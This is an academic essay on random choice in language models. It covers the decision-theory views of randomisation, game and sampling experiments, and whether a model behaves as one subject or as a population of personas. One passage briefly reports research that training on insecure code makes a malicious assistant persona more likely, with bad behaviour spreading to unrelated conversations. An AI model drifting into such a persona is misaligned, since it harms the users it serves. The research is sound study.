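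Agranov and Ortoleva used timing to separate deliberate randomization from drifts in mood or attention. Their participants chose between lotteries, answering each question three times, far apart and without warning. Later, they answered questions three times in a row and knew about the repetition. Someone whose mood or attention drifts should change answers only when the repetitions are far apart. But 71 percent of the participants changed an answer when the repetitions were in a row, compared with 90 percent when they were far apart. Most of them said they had done so on purpose, often to hedge, and 29 percent of all participants paid a small fee at least once to have their choice made by a simulated coin flip. In a separate test with ten times the stakes, half the participants still varied their answers.

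This is good evidence for deliberate randomisation if tastes stay the same for a few seconds. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random utility model with a new shock at every question would also fit their data. They found random choice almost only where neither lottery was clearly better. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the persistent randomness but found that difficulty didn't explain it. Their participants randomised when salient features of the lotteries favoured different options.

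Expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer a coin flip between two options. If one is worth 10 and the other 6, an even mixture is worth 8, less than the better option. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, trace the idea that people may strictly prefer a mixture to either of its parts to Machina (1985), *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*. Suppose a tenant doesn't know whether commuting time or rent will matter more, and judges every plan by its worst expected score. Apartment A scores 9 on commuting and 3 on rent, while apartment C scores 3 and 9. Each apartment alone has a worst score of 3, but a coin flip between them has an expected score of 6 on both, so the tenant prefers the coin flip.

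### Which explanations carry over to a language model?

A model in a fresh context has no moods that could change its tastes between draws, but each new reasoning trace may bring up different considerations. The nearest human parallel may be memory. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2025), in *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice*, study people who decide based on a random subset of their past experiences. If their behaviour settles down, they choose as a random utility model predicts.

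Noisy evaluation has a close mathematical counterpart. In the drift-diffusion model, which Agranov and Ortoleva use as their example, a person accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches b in favour of option p or −b in favour of option q. The evidence drifts towards the better option at α times the difference in utility. In continuous time, with noise of unit variance, the probability of choosing p is

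1 / (1 + exp(−2αb(u(p) − u(q)))).

This is softmax for two options at a temperature of 1/(2αb). The frequencies are the same, but the person evaluates the options noisily, whereas the network computes the same scores every time and the sampler adds the noise afterwards.

Indifference is harder to detect. A chooser passes Ok and Tserenjigmid's test if there is a single ranking, with ties allowed, whose top options in every menu are exactly the ones the chooser sometimes picks. Untruncated softmax always passes because it gives every option some probability, as if the model were indifferent between all of them. Ok and Tserenjigmid stress that passing proves little, because someone who picks x over y 99 percent of the time can also pass but probably prefers x.

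Softmax can also be interpreted as deliberate randomisation. Among all possible mixtures, it maximises the expected score plus T times the entropy, a measure of how evenly the mixture spreads its probability. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1, always picking the best option earns a total of 2, because its entropy is zero. The softmax mixture has an expected score of only 1.58, but its entropy adds 0.83, for a total of 2.41. The same frequencies therefore fit both a chooser who makes mistakes and a chooser with a taste for variety. Such a taste would be unusual, since the user sets its strength, T. To find out whether a model randomises deliberately, a researcher has to give it a reason to randomise and check whether the frequencies change accordingly.

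### Three ways to draw the boundary

The network-only view puts the sampler outside the agent. It rests on three premises:

1. A choice rule belongs to an agent only if the agent itself carries it out.
2. Given the same prompt, the network computes the same scores every time.
3. A user or provider sets the temperature, and a random number generator makes the draw. Either can change while the network stays the same.

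On this view, the agent's contribution ends with the scores. The view is attractive because traditional decision theory gives agents little reason to choose at random, and noise outside the agent doesn't have to be justified. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2021) notes that Bayesian decision theory justifies randomising essentially only to break ties, and even then any other tie-break is just as good. *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman, 2020) examines several ways to justify choosing at random and finds that all of them have difficult consequences.

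The best objection to treating the sampler's randomness as separate from the agent comes from reasoning models. The model's scores for the final answer letter depend on its reasoning trace, and a 500-token trace contains 500 of the sampler's draws. Setting the temperature to zero only replaces one decoding rule with another. The fact that someone else sets the temperature doesn't settle the question either, since a deadline set by someone else can make a person's choices noisier, and the noise is still the person's.

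The whole-system view counts the network and its sampler as one agent:

1. An agent's choice rule is whatever training or experience has shaped and whatever has consequences.
2. Reinforcement learning works through sampled answers. The training program draws several answers to a prompt and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.
3. Users receive sampled answers too, never the scores alone.

If the sampler's randomness is part of the agent's choice rule, then the sampled frequencies are that rule. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) point out in *UnpredictaBench* that temperature 1 preserves the distribution that training produced, which makes it a natural reference setting for this view.

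But training can shape a choice rule without selecting how random it is. Suppose A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0.9. Moving probability from B to A always raises the average reward, so training on reward alone pushes the model towards always choosing A. Any remaining randomness would be there only because training had not finished. Those who count the randomness as part of the agent's rule can reply that developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model chose A and B equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best trade-off is to choose A over B at odds of about 2.7 to 1. Training then does select a level of randomness, although the developer selected the penalty.

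The uncertainty view denies that the frequencies are a choice rule at all:

1. A model that has learned to predict text gives each continuation a probability that reflects how likely it is.
2. If a question has a best answer, the probability of the letter A therefore reflects how likely A is to be best.
3. Someone who is 62 percent sure that A is best should simply take A.

The frequencies would then measure belief, and the choice would be the most frequent answer. Icard, in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, similarly treats a person's degree of belief as a tendency to sample outcomes from an internal model. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suggest that the brain approximates probabilities by sampling instead of representing them explicitly. Under such theories, choice frequencies equal beliefs only if each choice rests on one sample. Someone with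 a 62 percent belief in A who took five mental samples and followed the majority would choose A 72 percent of the time.

The main difficulty for this view is that a model's output probabilities can differ greatly from those it can report. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that a coin lands heads 0.5 percent of the time, then asked it for a toss. The model put 67.8 percent of its probability on "Heads", although it could generally identify such distributions correctly. Beliefs about quality also can't explain why GPT-4o put nearly all its probability on one letter when Buchanan and Foster offered it two identical portfolios. The view is more plausible for factual questions, where a researcher can check whether answers with a 62 percent share are right about 62 percent of the time.

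### A game that rewards randomising

Foster's experiments from November 2026 give models a reason to randomise. The game is a version of matching pennies in which Row picks Top or Bottom and Column picks Left or Right at the same time. With a base prize of 100 dollars and a multiplier k, the prizes are:

| | Column picks Left | Column picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks Top | Row 100k, Column 100 | Row 100, Column 200 |
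| Row picks Bottom | Row 100, Column 200 | Row 200, Column 100 |

An opponent can exploit a predictable player, so in equilibrium each player randomises in a way that makes the other earn the same on average from either action. If Row picks Top with probability p, Column earns 100p + 200(1 − p) from Left and 200p + 100(1 − p) from Right. These are equal when p is one half, whatever k is. If Column picks Left with probability q, Row earns 100kq + 100(1 − q) from Top and 100q + 200(1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal when q is 1/k. Raising k, which increases Row's prize from Top and Left, should therefore change Column's behaviour but not Row's.

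Foster tested three open-weight and three commercial models at k = 2, 4 and 8, in both roles. Every decision took place in a fresh context. Twelve versions of each prompt varied the letters and the order of the actions, with 40 replies per version from the open-weight models and 10 from the commercial ones. The prompts didn't mention equilibrium or randomising, and the prizes were hypothetical. With reasoning on, the percentages were:

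| Model | Row picks Top, k = 4 | Row picks Top, k = 8 | Column picks Left, k = 4 | Column picks Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8 | 99.6 | 19.2 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.6 | 99.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 95.6 | 96.7 | 47.7 | 46.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98 | 93 | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96 | 98 | 38 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62 | 98 | 0 | 0 |

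All six models followed their own prize when playing as Row, as people do. In the human experiment that Foster adapted, 96 percent of participants chose Top at k = 8.

As in the games where neither action had an advantage, a share near one half can come from balancing the order in which the actions are listed. That explains Nemotron's 47 percent as Column, since it nearly always chose the action listed first. Gemma 4 31B without reasoning is an even clearer case. As Row at k = 4, it chose Top in exactly 50 percent of its one-letter answers, which is the equilibrium share, but it chose Top every time Top was listed first and never when Top was listed second.

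Gemma's choices as Column did vary within a single prompt when it reasoned. At k = 4, it chose Left between 10 and 27.5 percent of the time in each of the twelve versions, no more spread than chance would produce. Foster read ten of Gemma's Column replies from k = 4 and k = 8, five for each action. All ten calculated the equilibrium mixture correctly and then argued for one action. The argument for Right was its larger equilibrium weight. The argument for Left was that Column would earn the same either way, so the tie should go to the action with higher joint earnings. The variation seems to come from which argument the trace reached, and none of these replies contained an attempt to randomise.

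Foster also offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. Haiku used it in nearly every decision, and its average distance from the equilibrium frequencies fell to 2.2 percentage points, close to the 1.9 that perfect play would produce by chance. Gemma used the tool in 98 percent of decisions at k = 2 but in only 7 percent at k = 4 and k = 8, where Row's own prize was larger. Even with the tool available, an opponent who had learned a model's habits from half its replies would have earned 4 to 14 percent more than in equilibrium against four of the six models.

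### When the prompt states the probabilities

Poor play in the game could mean that a model chose the wrong mixture or that it couldn't carry out the right one. Foster's other task isolates the second problem. It has no opponent and no prizes, and it tells the model to pick one letter with probability π and the other with probability 1 − π, for nine values of π from 1/100 to 99/100.

With reasoning on, Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier letter in every reply with unequal probabilities. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840, when following the instruction would have produced about 166 and 666. The tool largely fixed this. These are the mean errors over the nine values, in percentage points:

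| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Expected from perfect draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The errors without the tool are about what a deterministic rule would give. Always taking the likelier letter would produce a mean error of 15.4 points, plus one ninth of the model's error when π is one half. Ignoring the instruction and flipping a fair coin would produce a mean error of 29 points.

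Qwen did better when it answered without reasoning, with a mean error of 9.1 points. It picked the named letter about 21 percent of the time when the target in the prompt was 25 percent, and about 31 percent of the time when the target was 33 percent. But it picked that letter about 18 percent of the time when the target was 1 percent. So the instruction influenced how random Qwen's answers were, but not reliably.

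The reasoning traces make the failure more puzzling. By Foster's keyword count, about 65 percent of Gemma's replies described the outcome of an imagined draw, such as a die roll. Yet the reply still ended with the more likely letter whenever the probabilities were unequal.

In another condition, the models made ten decisions in a row and saw a list of their earlier choices. When π was one half, five of the six came close to an even split by switching letters between consecutive decisions 80 to 99 percent of the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while independent draws would produce about 12 such sequences. When π was one third, Gemma picked the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences.

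Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, treat this kind of balancing as a sign of deliberate randomisation in people, because independent noise doesn't depend on earlier choices. By that standard, Gemma was aiming for the stated mixture. But it matched the mixture by filling a quota, and an opponent who saw the same list could often predict its next choice.

### Noise that nobody intended

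Foster's results suggest that these models don't reliably use sampling noise to carry out an intended mixture. They understand the instruction, since they follow it well when they have a random number. Without one, nearly every trace leads to the same letter, so the sampler's many random draws hardly affect the answer.

Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to sample from several stated distributions, 200 times each at temperature 1. For each distribution, one answer made up at least 98 percent of the responses. When they changed the target from 70 percent A and 30 percent B to 30 percent A and 70 percent B, the most frequent answer switched from A to B. The model evidently used the stated probabilities to pick the most likely option instead of sampling from them.

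Abaskohi and colleagues tested a wider range of models on 448 sampling tasks, including named distributions, random programs and shuffled lists. A model passed a task if a lenient statistical test detected no difference between 100 of its samples and the true distribution. No model passed more than 40 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed about 15 percent, and reasoning raised scores only somewhat.

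None of this shows that unintended noise is outside the agent's choice rule. A person in the drift-diffusion model doesn't intend to make mistakes, but the theory predicts how often they occur, and they are part of how that person chooses. Gemma's behaviour as Column could be similar. Foster read no reply in which Gemma aimed to choose Left one time in five, but anyone who played against Gemma under those conditions would see it choose Left at roughly that rate, whatever letters the prompt used. The evidence against deliberate randomisation is much stronger than the evidence against a noisy rule.

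### Making samples follow the stated probabilities

A model can also produce its own random number. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a random string and then compute its answer from the string. For a coin with a 30 percent chance of heads, the model might add up the characters' numerical codes, take the last two digits of the total, and answer heads if they are below 30.

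The string doesn't have to be perfectly random. Suppose the answer depends on whether the total is even, and each character independently has an odd code 90 percent of the time. The chance of an even total after n characters is

(1 + (−0.8)ⁿ) / 2.

With one character it is 10 percent, with ten about 55 percent, and with twenty about 51 percent. The bias shrinks because the effects of the individual characters multiply. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this result for independent characters. They also prove a related result for correlated characters, using a different way of turning the string into a number.

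They tested the method on a coin with a 30 percent chance of heads. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o's error score in all ten batches of 100 answers matched the score for answering tails every time. The string method cut the error by 92 percent. With the method, DeepSeek-R1 did as well as a real random number generator, and it was competitive at rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that had access to all earlier moves. Smaller models, typically those with fewer than 8 billion parameters, may fail at the arithmetic, and if a model uses only the first character of its string, any bias in that character carries over to its answers.

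The sampler supplies most of the randomness in such a string, so here a model does use sampling noise to carry out an intended mixture. This is a problem for the network-only view, because the network's own computation takes the noise as input. But the models needed an instruction to use the noise this way.

Arabi and colleagues change the probabilities themselves through training. In the reinforcement learning method they use, each answer's reward counts relative to the average of its group. If every answer in the group gets the same score for how well the group matches the target, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing. They therefore reward each answer separately:

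reward = 2 · (target probability of the answer − its share among the other answers).

Suppose the target is 70 percent A and 30 percent B, and a group of 64 answers contains 60 As and 4 Bs. Each A gets 2 × (0.70 − 59/63), or about −0.47, and each B gets 2 × (0.30 − 3/63), or about +0.50, so training makes B more likely.

After about an hour of training on one graphics processor, the model's probability of heads for the coin with a true chance of 0.5 percent fell from 67.8 to 4.1 percent, which is still about eight times the true chance. Training removed 67 percent of the excess error for most of the distributions the model had trained on, when tested with new parameters, and 36 percent for kinds of distribution it had not trained on. General test scores hardly changed. A separate training run on opinion surveys and urn draws removed 80 to 92 percent of the excess error on new questions of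 the same types, but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 2.1 points.

Changing the decoding helped much less. Even the best temperature for each target, chosen with knowledge of the right answer, removed only 19 percent of the error on the unfamiliar distributions. Arabi and colleagues also computed the untrained model's probabilities exactly for 27 targets and found large errors before any sampling. So although the sampler makes the random draw, the network largely determines how random the answer will be, and that contribution is the agent's own even if the agent is only the network.

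### When to count the randomness as the agent's

The strongest sign that randomness belongs to the agent is that it responds to instructions and stakes. Responses to instructions are easier to test. A researcher asks for 30 percent, then 60 percent, and checks whether the frequencies in repeated samples of each exact prompt match the request. Reasoning models fail this test without help but mostly pass it with the string method or a random number tool. Gemma also responded to stakes, choosing not to use the tool when its own prize was larger.

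Changing the stakes can also help distinguish mistakes from deliberate mixing. If utilities grow in proportion to the prizes and the noise stays the same, multiplying all prizes by ten should raise a 60 percent preference to about 98 percent. A deliberate randomiser might continue to mix, as half of Agranov and Ortoleva's participants did. In Foster's game, multiplying the base prize by ten changed no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points. This is weak evidence because the money was hypothetical and many of the shares were already close to 0 or 100 percent.

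The two repair methods differ in how much their answer frequencies change with the decoding settings. A model that puts 30 percent on heads and 70 percent on tails at temperature 1 will answer heads only about 16 percent of the time at temperature 0.5, however good its training was. With the string method, the share should stay near 30 percent at both temperatures as long as the strings remain varied, because the mapping from string to answer determines the share. At temperature 0, the model would produce practically the same string in every fresh context, and the mixture would disappear. A mixture that depends on an outside random number would persist even at temperature 0. If the frequencies change with the temperature, as they do in one-letter answers, whoever sets the temperature is partly responsible for them.

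To count as part of the agent's choice rule, the randomness also has to be present in deployment. Gemma's pooled share of 50 percent doesn't describe what any user sees, because every real prompt lists the actions in one particular order. Conversely, the network-only view is much less appealing for models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, whose users can't change the temperature.

How much the sampler's randomness matters depends on who is dealing with the model. A tenant who asks once can't tell a model that picks apartment A 62 percent of the time from one that always picks it. A company that uses the first model to advise 10,000 similar tenants will send about 3,800 of them elsewhere, and an opponent who has played against one copy of a model can use what they learned against the others. Predicting either outcome requires the choice frequencies of the whole system under its deployed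 settings, whether or not the randomness is part of the model's own choice rule.

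## Is one model one subject or a population of personas?

We can't tell from choice frequencies whether a model is one subject or a population if each answer comes from a fresh conversation, because a single chooser whose tastes change from run to run produces the same counts as a crowd of personas with fixed tastes. Other evidence suggests that the answer depends on training. Models trained only to predict text behave somewhat like a population, while chat assistants often behave more like one subject who gives nearly the same answer every time. The distinction matters because the margin of error for the same 5,000 answers can be less than half a percentage point or more than nine, depending on whom the answers are supposed to represent.

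### The same formula for one person and for many

The random utility formula adds up the weights of all the rankings that place an option highest on the menu. For data from one person, a ranking's weight is the chance that this person holds it at the moment of choosing; for data from a crowd, it is the share of people who always hold it. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, name both sources of random choice: people differ from one another, and the same person chooses differently on different occasions.

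Suppose half of a population always picks apartment A and the other half always picks B. Each apartment gets 50% of the choices, the same as if one chooser flipped a coin. More draws make the estimated shares more precise but don't distinguish the two cases. Changing the menu doesn't help either, because the formula gives the same shares for both cases on every menu.

An analyst who ignores the population reading can mistake disagreement for irrationality. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) illustrates this with the familiar cycle from the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, each held by a third of the population. An analyst who treats the population as one representative person would find that person's preferences inconsistent, although every member's preferences are consistent.

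Separate samples can still show what kind of variation is present if the researcher assumes more about the choosers. Suppose one question offers 30 dollars for sure or an 80 percent chance of 45 dollars. A second question divides both chances by four, offering a 25 percent chance of 30 dollars or a 20 percent chance of 45 dollars. Anyone who maximises expected utility prefers the 30-dollar option in both questions or in neither. So if choices vary only because tastes vary, the 30-dollar option must get the same share of choices in both questions.

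If a subject instead has one fixed taste and noisy evaluations, dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, while the noise stays the same size. Under Luce's formula, an 80 percent share for the 30-dollar option would then fall to 59 percent. Echenique and Tserenjigmid compare this model, which adds noise to a fixed utility function, with one in which the utility function itself is random. If the share stayed the same after the chances were divided, that would suggest that tastes vary, but it would not show whether they vary within one chooser or between many.

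### What a second answer adds

A researcher needs at least two answers from the same subject to tell a single changeable chooser from a population of choosers with fixed tastes. If the researcher asks the two-apartment question twice in one conversation, the answers will always match if each conversation draws one member of such a population, but only half the time if a single chooser flips a coin for each answer. With three apartments chosen 62, 30 and 8 percent of the time, the population's answers would still always match, while the single chooser's would match about 48 percent of the time (0.62² + 0.30² + 0.08²).

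The test is harder to interpret for a language model than for a person. People can carry a taste from one question to the next without expressing it, whereas a language model can carry over only the text of the conversation. If it answers with single letters, no hidden persona persists between answers, and an earlier "A" has the same effect on the next answer whether the model produced it or the researcher typed it.

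Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then asks yes-or-no questions about it. The chatbot gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without having chosen an object, and each answer rules out more objects. If the user gives up and asks for the object, then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the answers. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the model similarly keeps a distribution over possible characters and narrows it as the conversation goes on. They also note that the chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue. A reasoning trace could fix a persona in the same way, if the trace stays in the conversation.

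Matching answers may therefore mean that the first answer narrowed down which persona is answering, or that the model simply sticks to the answer already in the conversation. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) gives a reason to take the second explanation seriously. It reports that Llama 3.1 sometimes answered the same question differently depending on the conversation before it.

Asking two different questions that depend on the same taste can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose that, in fresh conversations, the model favours a short commute in 62 percent of answers about choosing an apartment and 40 percent of answers about choosing a job. If the apartment answer only reveals which persona is answering, it predicts the job answer, but asking the apartment question first leaves the job share at 40 percent. If the model instead copies its apartment answer half the time, the job share rises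 to 51 percent (half of 62 plus half of 40). Detecting this shift 80 percent of the time takes about 320 conversations with the job question alone and 320 with the apartment question first. The shift wouldn't prove copying, because the apartment question itself might make commuting more salient. Asking the same question twice can't reveal copying, because copied answers leave the overall shares unchanged.

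Statements with opposite meanings provide another check. Someone who agrees with "You distrust people" should disagree with "You trust what people say", but a model that repeats its previous rating would agree with both. *CAPE* (2025), a study of personality tests for language models, compared 73 pairs of opposite statements with 38 pairs of similar ones, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others". The models were consistent on the similar pairs but less consistent on the opposite pairs, so consistent answers to similar questions are weak evidence of a stable persona.

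With many questions, survey researchers use Cronbach's α to measure how closely the answers go together:

α = r/(r − 1) · (1 − sum of the variances of the answers / variance of their total).

Here r is the number of questions. If answers are independent, the variance of the total equals the sum of the variances, and α is 0. If two answers always match, the variance of the total is twice that sum, and α is 1. In the apartment example, α is 0 when 50 percent of the answers match and 1 when 100 percent match.

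Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, show how much a researcher can miss by asking questions separately. They trained language models on people's answers to the European Social Survey and tested them on countries that were not in the training data. Each figure below is an average error for Qwen3.5-9B, and lower is better:

| How the model answered | Error in α | Error in the shares for single questions |
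|---|---|---|
| Each question separately | 0.493 | 0.014 |
| In sequence, with earlier answers visible | 0.089 | 0.045 |
| Whole questionnaires, reweighted to match the shares | 0.028 | 0.014 |

When the model answered each question separately, it matched the share of people giving each answer well but hardly reproduced which answers tend to come from the same person. Showing the model its earlier answers fixed most of this problem but made the shares less accurate. The third method generates complete questionnaires and then changes how often it uses each one, which preserves the links between answers. These models were trained on human questionnaires, so the results don't show how strongly an ordinary chat assistant's answers would be correlated.

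### The case for a population

Language models learn from text by a huge number of authors. To continue a forum discussion, a model has to predict what each participant would write next, and their opinions may conflict. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a model at this stage as a mixture over authors:

P(u | c) = ∫ P(u | c, z) · P(z | c) dz.

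Here c is the text so far, u is the continuation, and z is the author's personality and state of mind. We can picture the model first drawing an author who fits the text and then drawing what that author would write. The formula has the same form as the average over reasoning traces, except that we can't observe z directly.

On this view, each new conversation has a new author. Kang and colleagues point out that a short description, such as age and income, fits many people. If two runs with the same description produce a thrifty tenant and an extravagant one, neither run is wrong. To keep the same tenant, the researcher has to add each new trait to the prompt or start with a long life story.

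Researchers used models as populations well before this description. According to *S²-MAS* (2026), Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 short backstories of people with different backgrounds and compared each group's answers with real surveys. Aher and colleagues (2023) used language models to replicate experiments on people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) credits these two papers with popularising "silicon samples", simulated respondents that stand in for real ones. Park and colleagues later built simulated versions of 1,052 Americans from interviews and surveys. They judged each simulation against how consistently the person repeated their own answers, which is a fairer standard than perfect agreement.

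Kang and colleagues also tested the mixture idea by comparing seven pretrained models with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. If a model has learned the distribution of human replies, it should predict human replies about as well as its own. The pretrained models predicted both nearly equally well. The instruction-trained models predicted their own replies very well and human replies much less well.

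This is good evidence that pretraining preserves human variety in dialogue, but it doesn't establish that a pretrained model contains separate, consistent individuals. A model could match the overall distribution and still mix incompatible traits in one speaker. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that pretrained models may lose track of a person's state of mind over long conversations. Their study also measured replies in conversations rather than choices from menus.

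### The case for one subject

Most people use models that developers have trained further after pretraining to act as helpful assistants, partly by rewarding the answers the developers prefer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that this later training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this view, when someone asks a chat model to choose an apartment, the choice is mainly the Assistant's.

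Even on this account, a distribution over possible Assistants may remain after further training, although a much narrower one. Marks and colleagues describe that training as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Training a model to write insecure code, for example, makes a malicious Assistant more likely, and the model then behaves badly in unrelated conversations too. The character can also change during use. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default persona to a direction in a model's internal activations and finds that some ordinary conversations push the model away from that persona. Two answers far apart in a long conversation might therefore come from somewhat different characters.

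The strongest behavioural evidence that a model is one subject is that its answers often don't vary when a question is repeated. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o five personas and 20 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, and asked each combination 50 times at temperature 1. In 57 of the 100 combinations, all 50 answers were the same. In 80 of the 100, one answer appeared more than 90 percent of the time.

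These results are evidence against the idea that the model samples from a population of people when it is given a single persona prompt. Each persona consisted of six attributes, such as age, education and political party. Real people who share all six still disagree, so a model that drew a new person for every call should have given more varied answers. But the results are compatible with a population across prompts, in which each persona is a subject with its own fixed tastes and therefore tends to repeat its answers.

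The simulated population was inaccurate, however. On 100 survey questions, with one answer from each of 100 personas, the error was 0.46, meaning 46 percent of the simulated answers would have to move to another option to match the survey. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the percentages for the whole population, the error was 0.22. Choosing personas with the same backgrounds as the actual respondents didn't reduce the error, which was 0.48.

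So the model had information about how opinions vary that its individual answers didn't reflect. The advantage of asking for percentages may be smaller in newer models. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses a simulation's accuracy as an equivalent number of human respondents. These are its figures for averaging 16 simulated individuals and for asking for the shares directly:

| Model | Sixteen personas | Shares stated directly |
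|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 22.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16.0 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.5 | 7.0 (read from token probabilities) |

Jang and colleagues traced the lack of variation to the training that follows pretraining. They told the open model OLMo-2 to sample from stated distributions at each stage of its training. The average error rose from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Training in general doesn't seem to be the cause. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, but not on instructions, had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the original and 0.54 for the instruction-trained version.

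One weakness of these comparisons is that only the pretrained models got worked examples in their prompts. Jang and colleagues therefore also kept the prompt fixed and added the weight changes from instruction training to the pretrained model in steps. The error rose as they added more. All of these models were small, with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the tests used artificial targets instead of opinions. The stage-by-stage figures show models losing the ability to sample on request, which isn't quite the same as losing personas.

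Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, found even less variation in judgements about language. They studied sentences such as "Even Mike can bake a cake", which suggests that Mike isn't much of a baker, and "Only Mike can bake a cake", which suggests the opposite. Llama 3.3 70B rated the ability of the person in each of 60 sentences from 1 to 5, with four layouts of the scale and 20 runs per prompt at temperature 1. All 2,400 of its ratings for the "only" sentences were 5, whereas the 108 human participants gave these sentences an average of 4.31. The model's ratings stayed highly stable when Brousse and Radpour varied the temperature from 0 to 2 on some of the sentences.

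Brousse and Radpour conclude that repeated runs of a model show noise around one fixed judgement, whereas answers from different people show real differences in interpretation. Their data support this for these sentences, but not as a general rule, because a population whose members agree on a question also gives constant answers. Detecting a population requires questions on which its members would disagree, and a rating at the end of the scale leaves little room for disagreement.

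Low variation can also depend on the prompt's wording. When Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the persona text, the survey error fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. The varied prompts also revealed differences between Democratic and Republican personas on 33 of 50 questions, compared with 27 before. A single prompt can therefore hide differences between personas, although varying the prompt also mixes those differences with the model's sensitivity to wording.

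### Why separate samples can't establish a preference reversal

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a safe bet over a risky one but put a higher price on the risky one. These reversals were striking because the same person gave both answers. A researcher who samples a language model in fresh contexts has no such pairs of answers, since the choice comes from one call and the prices come from others.

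A preregistered experiment in 2026 used 28 pairs of bets and made 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings. In separate calls, the model chose between two bets, priced the safe one or priced the risky one, with ten samples of each.

Write p for the share of answers that choose the safe bet, and q for the probability that a randomly drawn price for the safe bet is higher than a randomly drawn price for the risky one, with ties split evenly. If we pair choices and prices at random, they disagree with probability

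p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

With p at 80 percent and q at 35 percent, the formula gives 59 percent disagreement. But random pairing assumes that a subject's choice and prices are unrelated. If p and q are both 50 percent, the formula gives 50 percent disagreement, even if half the personas always favour the safe bet and the other half always favour the risky one, so that none ever reverses.

The experiment therefore also reported a lower bound, |p − q|. If 80 percent of a population chooses the safe bet and only 35 percent prices it higher, at least 45 percent must choose it without pricing it higher. The most favourable pairing puts the population into these groups:

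| | Prices the safe bet higher | Prices the risky bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the safe bet | 35% | 45% |
| Chooses the risky bet | 0% | 20% |

The least favourable pairing gives 85 percent disagreement, so the separate samples only narrow the rate to between 45 and 85 percent. Under random pairing, the four models' disagreement rate averaged 48.4 percent at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 percent at the highest. The lower bounds averaged 34.2 and 27.1 percent, respectively.

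Sampling error inflates these bounds, because the absolute difference between two noisy shares is almost always positive. With ten samples of each answer, and p and q both truly one half, the bound would average about 16 percentage points by chance. Chance should push p above q as often as below it, but the disagreements mostly went one way. At the lowest settings, the models chose the safe bet and priced the risky one higher in 38.9 percent of random pairings, and did the opposite in 9.5 percent. The difference, 29.4 points, is the average of p − q, because the product pq cancels. At the highest settings the average was 20.1 points, so noise alone is a poor explanation.

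The bound also assumes that q can be calculated by randomly pairing the two prices, which come from different calls. Suppose half the personas price the safe bet at 4 dollars and the risky one at 5, and the other half price them at 8 and 9. Every persona values the risky bet more and chooses it, so p is zero and there are no reversals. But random pairing matches a safe price of 8 with a risky price of 5 a quarter of the time. This makes q 25 percent, so the bound implies at least 25 percent disagreement.

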